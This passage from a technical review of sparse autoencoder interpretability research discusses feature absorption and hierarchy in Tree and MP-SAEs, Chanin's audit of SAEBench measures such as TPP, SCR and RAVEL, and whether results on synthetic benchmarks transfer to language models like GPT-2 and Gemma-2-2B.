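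The MP-SAE's place in this table agrees with SynthSAEBench-16k but contradicts the result on the small planted tree, where it exactly recovered the hierarchy when siblings overlapped little. It is less clear that the cause is the same as in SynthSAEBench-16k. Showing that the MP-SAE fits superposition noise in GPT-2 would require knowing which firings are false, and the extra absorption in both language models also fits Chanin's conjecture that the greedy encoder absorbs more.

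Tree SAE has no reported test on a planted tree, but the toy calculations predict some of its behaviour. A gate should stop full absorption, and Tree SAE had little of it. More surprisingly, Tree SAE reconstructed GPT-2's activations better than the flat TopK SAE did, even though a gate restricts which latents can fire together and so cannot reduce the error of the best possible dictionary. The gate may help by giving the encoder an extra test, which lets a child's latent respond to a fairly weak signal without firing on inputs where its parent is off. A single weighted sum cannot do this. Cao and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

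Cao and colleagues also counted how many parent-child pairs each SAE had learned. They sampled 100 parent latents, found likely children for each, and trained a linear probe to detect the inputs on which each child fires. A pair counted as valid if both latents were among the five whose directions were most similar to the probe's. Tree SAEs had far more valid pairs than the other SAEs, whether the children came from the tree's own links or from a version of masked cosine similarity.

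This result may not carry over to a planted tree, because a correct parent latent can fail this test if it is perpendicular to its child, as in the two-feature example. Tree SAE's training loss also pushes parents and children towards the condition the test measures. The first-letter scores are better evidence for the method, because Cao and colleagues did not design their SAE around them.

### An audit of the language-model benchmarks

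Most comparisons between SAEs for language models use SAEBench, a public suite that includes sparse probing, targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and spurious correlation removal (SCR). Chanin audited six of its measures, and the synthetic part of the audit gave evidence against TPP and SCR. SCR's correlation with MCC falls from 0.65 when the test removes 10 latents to −0.64 when it removes 500, so at 500 latents better dictionaries tend to get lower SCR scores.

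Chanin also tested the measures on real SAEs. He ran each one five times on a single Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed, and calculated how far apart two single-run scores must be before the difference is reliable at the 95% level:

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
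| RAVEL, disentanglement score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing on 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

RAVEL tests whether someone can use latents to change one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, without changing others, such as its language. For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself.

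Chanin also checked whether scores improve as an SAE trains, following two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs through 1.5 billion tokens. When the tests removed 500 latents, both TPP and SCR scores fell during training. At the standard setting of 10 latents, SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs but not for the Matryoshka SAEs, so the SCR gap between the two kinds depends partly on training length.

Chanin also shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that every latent had the wrong direction. Sparse probing and automated interpretability scores stayed the same because they depend only on when latents fire, while TPP, SCR and RAVEL scores collapsed. Measures that ignore directions are a problem for research on hierarchy, because absorption damages the child's direction as well as the parent's firing. Of the measures here that depend on directions, only RAVEL's disentanglement score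 is also stable, and Chanin could not check it on synthetic data because it requires real facts about the world.

These failures weaken several claims of transfer. Bussmann and colleagues reported large leads for Matryoshka SAEs on TPP and SCR, but those leads are now weak evidence. The SAEs' lead on sparse probing is more credible because that measure did track MCC on synthetic data, but it was smaller and clearest at low L0. Chanin left absorption out of the audit because it measures one specific failure rather than overall quality. The absorption result is therefore the strongest language-model evidence for the toy account, but nobody has checked the absorption measure against planted features.

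Benchmark scores are least reliable for comparing similar SAEs. Chanin trained Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many prefixes they sampled at each step, with three seeds for each version. Only 7 of 34 scores distinguished the versions better than chance. Four of these were reconstruction measures, and the others were two versions of the large probing test and RAVEL's disentanglement score. When the SAEs were very different, the measures agreed more, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the similar SAEs. The scores may therefore be adequate for detecting large differences between architectures, but they are unreliable for fine distinctions such as which prefix weighting is best for Gemma-2-2B.

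Part of this argument is circular, because the audit uses synthetic data to judge the language-model measures, while claims of transfer use language-model measures to judge the synthetic data. If SynthSAEBench-16k is unlike a real model, a measure could fail there but work on Gemma, or the reverse. The repeated runs and the training curves avoid this circularity because they use real SAEs and don't require knowing the true features. SCR and TPP have problems on those tests too, so the case against them does not depend on the synthetic data being realistic.

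Even a stable measure may be a poor test of whether an SAE has found the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues built baselines on real activations, forcing either the latents' directions or their firing patterns to be random. These baselines scored about as well as fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Chanin's random SAE fell further behind the trained one on sparse probing, scoring 0.744 against 0.858. His encoder was entirely random apart from a threshold tuned to give the right L0, whereas training could presumably still adapt the unconstrained parts of the other baselines. In both studies, an SAE could get much of a typical score without learning the right features.

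### What nobody knows about real features

A generator needs settings that nobody can measure in a language model, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that real networks may also contain phenomena they have not thought to model. The choice of settings can substantially change how well a metric appears to work. When Chanin repeated part of his audit on variants of SynthSAEBench-16k, the correlation between SCR and MCC among trained SAEs was 0.65 on the standard model, 0.90 when strengths varied 2.5 times as much, and −0.10 when features fired 1.5 times as often. These numbers are rough because each variant had only five trained SAEs.

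Toy data may differ most from language models in firing strengths. The latent for "short" fires much more strongly than its parent's latent, while the standard benchmark gives all features nearly the same strength. A wide enough spread of strengths within each feature also moved L1 SAEs from the worst MCC to the best, so a wrong guess about the spread could reverse part of the ranking.

Learned dictionaries give some hints about tree shape, but these depend partly on how the dictionaries were trained. Cao and colleagues found that latents with the same parent in a Tree SAE fired together less than 3% of the time. This is weak evidence for the mutually exclusive siblings in SynthSAEBench, because their two-layer SAE with an L0 of 32 allows only about 6 active latents in the second layer, spread over 26 active latents in the first. Siblings would rarely fire together under that limit even if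 the underlying concepts often occurred together.

They also measured the overlap between parent and child directions, for pairs in which the parent fires whenever the child does. The average absolute cosine similarity was 0.044 in a Tree SAE and 0.060 in a TopK SAE. Two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions would average about 0.029, so these pairs are close to perpendicular, as most of the toys assume. But the sample is biased. Full absorption stops the parent's latent from firing on child inputs, so absorbed pairs, which overlap more, are missing. The sample also includes accidental pairs, which would lower the average.

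Real links between features also often form a graph rather than a tree, as Bussmann and colleagues found in their language-model SAEs, so a feature can have several parents. Each extra parent increases the L1 saving from absorption. If a child and its four parents are orthogonal and equally strong, one merged latent can replace five, and the L1 penalty on a child input falls from 5 to $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. A planted one-level tree understates this effect, but a deep tree comes closer because a child fires with all its ancestors.

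Some features may not be single directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mention that a feature could instead cover a manifold (a curved set of points), or that the softmax step in a transformer, which turns scores into proportions that add up to one, could confine activations to polytopes (solid shapes with flat sides). A curved feature could produce false hierarchies. For example, if a model placed the days of the week around a circle centered away from the origin, an SAE might learn one latent for the offset, which fires on every day, and one for each day's part of the circle. These latents would look like a parent with seven mutually exclusive children, although the model has a single curved feature.

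### Does failure on easy data predict failure on real data?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso answer these doubts with a lower-bound argument that a method failing in the easy case is unlikely to succeed in the hard one. They find that SAEs fall short even when every concept is a linear direction by construction, so they place the bottleneck in the architectures and their training. A common alternative explanation for SAEs' poor results on language models is that the models' concepts may not be linear directions. The synthetic results show that linear features alone would not make current SAEs succeed, which supports part of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's claim. They don't show that real features are linear, so nonlinear features and shortcomings in the SAEs could both contribute to the poor results on language models.

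We can check the argument against a few cases. As it predicts, MP-SAEs did poorly on SynthSAEBench-16k and showed heavy feature absorption on both Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 small. Their success on the small tree did not carry over to these language models.

The crowded test by Korznikov and colleagues is at least partly a counterexample. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered fewer than 10% of its planted features, even though the features were independent and linear. But on Gemma-2-2B, a JumpReLU SAE had a latent that detected S-words with an F1 of 0.81, and a Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of only 0.05. First letters are common, simple concepts, so these SAEs could still be missing most of what the model represents. Even so, a researcher who had seen only the crowded test would not have expected such good latents.

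Taken strictly, the lower-bound argument also rules out every method, because no SAE fully recovers SynthSAEBench-16k. Ranking the methods requires the further assumption that a method with a smaller error than another on synthetic data will also have a smaller error on a real model. The L1 SAE ranks higher when strengths vary widely, so the order can change even between two versions of the same generator.

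A failure on synthetic data is more likely to carry over to language models if researchers know its cause and can show that the cause is also present in real data. Absorption meets this standard best. It happens because an SAE can use fewer active latents when one concept implies another, as a word implies its first letter, and the "short" experiment found the expected mechanism in a real model. The MP-SAE's tendency to fit leftover features may also carry over, since an SAE for a language model presumably leaves out many features too. Failures in very crowded data are the least informative, because they depend on the number of simultaneously active features per dimension, which nobody has measured in a language model.
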